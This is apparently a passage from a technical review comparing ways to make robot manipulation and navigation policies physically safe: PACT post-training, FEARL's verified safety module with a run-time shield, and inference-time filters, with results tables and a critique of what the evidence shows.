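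### How safe PACT makes a policy

Wu and colleagues tested PACT on seven simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. An episode counted as safe if the gripper poked nothing, no object fell more than 5 cm, and no released object tipped by more than 60 degrees. DP is an ordinary diffusion policy, DP3 takes 3D points as input, and RDT-1B is a general policy like π0.5.

| Base policy | Task success before PACT | Task success after | Safe episodes before PACT | Safe episodes after |
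|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| DP3 | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

The average gains are 23 percentage points in success and 21 in safety. The abstract gives 30.7% and 31.0%, which these results don't reproduce. It also covers four tasks on a real robot, where the gains were larger: 36.8% in task progress and 36.0% in safe episodes, with 25 trials per task. (The robot poured from a capped bottle, so nobody had to mop up.)

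The method uses no task reward, but its costs explain a good part of the large increase in success. A pour counts as successful only if the bottle's mouth is above the cup, and the formula for pouring rewards almost exactly that. DP's success rate on this task rose from 38% to 86%. A cost for hitting a bystander's hand wouldn't help with pouring in this way, so the results don't show that safety training raises success in general.

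Wu and colleagues also compared PACT with JM2D, an inference-time guardrail. On four tasks with DP, JM2D raised average success from 58% to 76% and the share of safe episodes from 36% to 50%. PACT reached 86% and 71%. Training did better on every task, but the comparison covers only one guardrail, and PACT's developers ran it. A more informative test would apply PACT's own push at run time, with the same object positions. Wu and colleagues used a policy guided this way to collect training episodes, but their results tables don't include its scores.

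They report essentially no added run-time overhead, because the robot runs the same policy with different weights and nothing checks its actions. π0.5 takes 92 milliseconds per chunk on their hardware, while a filter such as KNOWS needs more than half that time for a single control step. However, more than a third of π0.5's episodes still contained a violation after training, and no filter was running that could have stopped it.

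Sinha and colleagues ask how far training after pretraining can improve safety without eroding a model's general competence. The policies collapsed without gradual tightening, which shows that such training can erode competence. With gradual tightening they improved, but Wu and colleagues report results only for the tasks they trained on. A π0.5 that has learned to pour safely may have become worse at folding laundry, and these tests wouldn't detect it.

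### Hard constraints and a module small enough to verify

Wu and colleagues call alignment "a risk-reduction mechanism rather than a formal safety guarantee". The lack of a formal guarantee is the best argument for training-free filters. The filter of Park and colleagues, for example, requires every action to keep the gripper clear of all obstacles. An engineer can state this rule before the robot enters a room and check afterwards whether the program enforced it.

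Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) point out in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that testing a trained policy is a poor substitute. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 100,000 episodes, a developer would need about 300,000 episodes without a failure. Even then, the robot might fail in a situation the tests didn't cover.

FEARL trains the policy and also proves a property of it. Current tools can't verify a network with billions of parameters, so FEARL splits the policy in two. A large controller processes the camera image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 units each, takes these numbers and readings from simple sensors and chooses the action. Because this module replaces the part of the policy that produces the actions, FEARL is not an add-on for a frozen policy.

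In the version built on SmolVLA, a VLA, a wheeled robot has to reach a named area of a room. The module takes 16 numbers from the controller and 11 distances from a laser scanner, then chooses whether to turn left, turn right or drive forward. Reinforcement learning trains the module together with a small set of weights added to the VLA, while the image layers stay frozen. In other versions, Corsi and colleagues trained the controller on labelled examples or had it imitate a simpler teacher policy.

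The proof concerns rules of the form "if the sensor readings are in this range, the module does not choose that action". One rule forbids driving forward when the three central distances are all under 20 cm. The rule must hold for every list of numbers the controller could send, so a hallucinated scene can't cause a violation. But the proof covers only the rule as written, which would not apply if a chair leg blocked just one of the three laser beams.

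The guarantee is also statistical. A program divides the module's possible inputs into boxes, tests sampled points, and certifies the boxes that appear safe. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. For inputs outside that volume, a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces the unsafe ones.

Corsi and colleagues turn this into a bound on how often the robot breaks a rule:

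$$\text{violation rate} \le \rho\,\bar d\,\mu(\mathcal{X}_{\text{certified}}).$$

Here $\rho$ is the 0.5%, $\mu$ is the certified share of the input volume, and $\bar d$ measures how unevenly the robot's time is spread over the possible inputs. In one indoor version the certified share is 78.9%. If the robot visited all inputs equally often, $\bar d$ would be 1 and the bound 0.4%. If it spent all its time in one hundredth of the volume, $\bar d$ would be at least 100 and the bound no better than 39%. That version has 23 inputs, and a real robot probably visits a far smaller part of them, so the formula promises very little. The test results are better evidence:

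| Environment | Certified volume | Success and violations without shield | Success and violations with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1%, 1.3% | 71.3%, 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1%, 2.7% | 68.2%, 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6%, 1.6% | 87.2%, 0% | 0.74% |

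The loss of success was small, as Corsi and colleagues say, except with the VLA, where the shield replaced about one action in 90 and success fell by 12 percentage points. The VLA version also had a larger certified volume than the custom controller but needed about nine times as many replacements, so certified volume doesn't reliably predict how much the shield will interfere.

On a real robot with a similar policy, the shield replaced 7.8% of actions. The robot succeeded in 11 of 18 episodes both with and without the shield. It collided in 5 episodes without the shield and in none with it. With only 18 episodes, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as about 15%.

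FEARL's rules cover only what its simple sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues note that the module can't recognise, for example, that a glass has been placed too near the edge of a table. A hard constraint and the broader approach of Sinha and colleagues therefore conflict less than they seem to. The constraint handles measurable dangers, including some that training didn't cover. Training, or a layer with some understanding of the scene, has to handle the others.

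*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (Felix and Yanase, 2026) proposes going further by building safety into pretraining, so that the model learns it rather than having it added as a separate filter. The proposal comes from a robot company and includes no safety test results. Its design still uses inference-time layers. The robot stops or calls a human when it detects an unfamiliar situation, and its commands pass through tested low-level controllers that the model can't bypass.

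### Training a policy to work with its filter

If a safety filter's corrections take the arm to positions the policy didn't see in training, a developer can add demonstrations that cover them. InteR-VLA (Huang et al.) takes this approach. It keeps the filter and trains the VLA on more diverse demonstrations, so that the VLA copes better when the filter intervenes. This is the most direct way to address the problem of recovery. Operators probably don't need to stage anything dangerous to record the demonstrations. They could start with the gripper 15 cm too high and no bottle on the table, then bring the gripper back to the bowl. Predicting where a filter will push the arm is harder.

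Another way is to train the policy on recorded corrections. Wu and colleagues compared PACT with one version of this, called PLD. The base policy starts each episode, and a copy guided by the safety costs takes over after 60% of the time limit. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded episodes. On the same four tasks, this raised DP's average success from 58% to 66% and the share of safe episodes from 36% to 51%. Repeating the procedure with fresh episodes raised success to 72%, but the safe share was 49%. Imitating episodes that the guided copy had controlled from the start worked better, with 73% success and 63% of episodes safe. The guided copy was switched off in all these tests, so they show what a policy can learn from corrections, but not how well it would work with a filter still running.

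A run-time monitor can also help developers decide what to record. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines monitors that detect failures during operation with a method that traces successes and failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them most. Developers could perhaps apply the same method to episodes in which a filter intervened often, then remove or replace the demonstrations responsible.

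Measuring what training adds to a filter requires testing the original policy and the trained one, each with and without the filter. PACT and SafeDojo compare training with an inference-time method but never combine the two. FEARL compares training plus a shield with training alone, but does not test the shield on a controller that was not trained for safety. Its low replacement rates may be due to the training, or the tasks may have required few corrections. Adding a collision filter to a policy after PACT would be an easy experiment, though the filter would do little to stop a gripper from poking the object it is supposed to pick up.
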